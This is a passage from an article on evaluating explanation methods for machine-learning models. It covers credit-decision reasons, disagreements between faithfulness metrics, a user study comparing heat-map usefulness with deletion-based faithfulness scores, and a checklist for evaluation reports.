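A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and recent applications, but correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone isn't always better. Suppose the model adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting either one alone leaves the penalty in place, so both would seem irrelevant. Shanklin and colleagues' analysis gives good grounds for choosing the reference profile, but it doesn't determine how to handle such interactions.

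### Different questions or unreliable metrics?

Shanklin and colleagues quote an earlier, more critical study led by Miró-Nicolau (2025), which concluded that some metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". If that is right, it may be better to respond to a disagreement by discarding a metric than by looking for a use that suits it.

Reliable metrics can disagree, as the four-feature example shows, but a difference in purpose doesn't justify every metric. A lender has a reason to ask how the model would treat a borderline applicant, but hardly anyone needs to know how a language model would behave with most of its internal signals replaced by zeros. When using zeros reverses a ranking, poor measurement is therefore the likelier explanation. The distinction isn't always this clear, and Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of replacement value can be part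 of the question in one setting and a technical detail in another.

An evaluator should test each metric's reliability first, then consider whether the reliable ones suit the purpose. Choosing the metric and any reference profile before seeing the results is also safer. Otherwise a developer could pick the metric on which its own method scores best, or a lender could pick the reference profile that produces the most harmless-looking reasons.

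Sarpong and Commey suggest a similar order for investigating disagreements between attribution methods. The evaluator first checks that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, then compares how they define a missing feature and what reference they use. Next, the evaluator estimates how much error comes from approximations, for example by running each method with more samples. Only a disagreement that remains after these checks is evidence about the methods themselves.

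### Do faithful explanations help people?

None of these checks meets Doshi-Velez and Kim's original condition, that someone validate the formal measure with people. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether faithfulness scores indicate how useful explanations are. They collected data from 1,150 participants in three scenarios:

- telling huskies from wolves, where the model relied on the background instead of the animal;
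- telling apart two families of leaves, which non-experts find hard;
- telling kit foxes from red foxes, which the model often confused.

In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the model's predictions and, depending on their group, a heat map for each. They then predicted the model's output on seven new images without heat maps, so the heat maps could not reveal the answer. The usefulness score compares each group's accuracy with that of people who never saw a heat map, so a score of 1 means no benefit. One group saw heat maps unrelated to the model.

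| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion (which covers parts of the image in turn) and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies and wolves. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly with the leaves. None of the methods helped with the foxes.

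Colin and colleagues then compared usefulness with faithfulness, which they measured with the deletion curve. Faithfulness predicted usefulness poorly, and the two may even have had a slightly negative relation. In the two scenarios where heat maps helped, the least useful methods were among those with the best faithfulness scores. The researchers suggest that heat maps fail on the foxes because they show which parts of the image the model used but not which features it detected there. Knowing that the ears mattered doesn't help people if both foxes' ears look alike to them.

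The comparison covers only six methods in each scenario, so the negative relation could easily be due to chance. The deletion score also has the damaged-input problem, so it may not have measured faithfulness. The experiment doesn't show whether faithful explanations were unhelpful or the score failed to identify the faithful ones. Either way, a good deletion score was not evidence that a heat map would help its users.

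This agrees with more recent results from Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, who found that standard scores were a poor guide to how people judged explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* treats usefulness as a quality separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

### What an evaluation report should state

Sarpong and Commey and Shanklin and colleagues both ask researchers to publish the assumptions behind their scores. Together with the checks above, this suggests that a report should state:

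- the model and its version, the feature of the output that the explanation is about, and the intended use;
- the comparisons, the assessment rule and the aggregation, with the reason for each;
- the settings, including replacement values, prompts, random seeds, and any predictor or judge model;
- the scores of random explanations and of explanations made without access to the trained model;
- whether the metric ranked a known better explanation above a known worse one;
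- how the ranking changed under other reasonable settings;
- the number of independent inputs, the inputs discarded and why, and confidence intervals for the differences between methods;
- results from people, if the report claims that the explanations help them.
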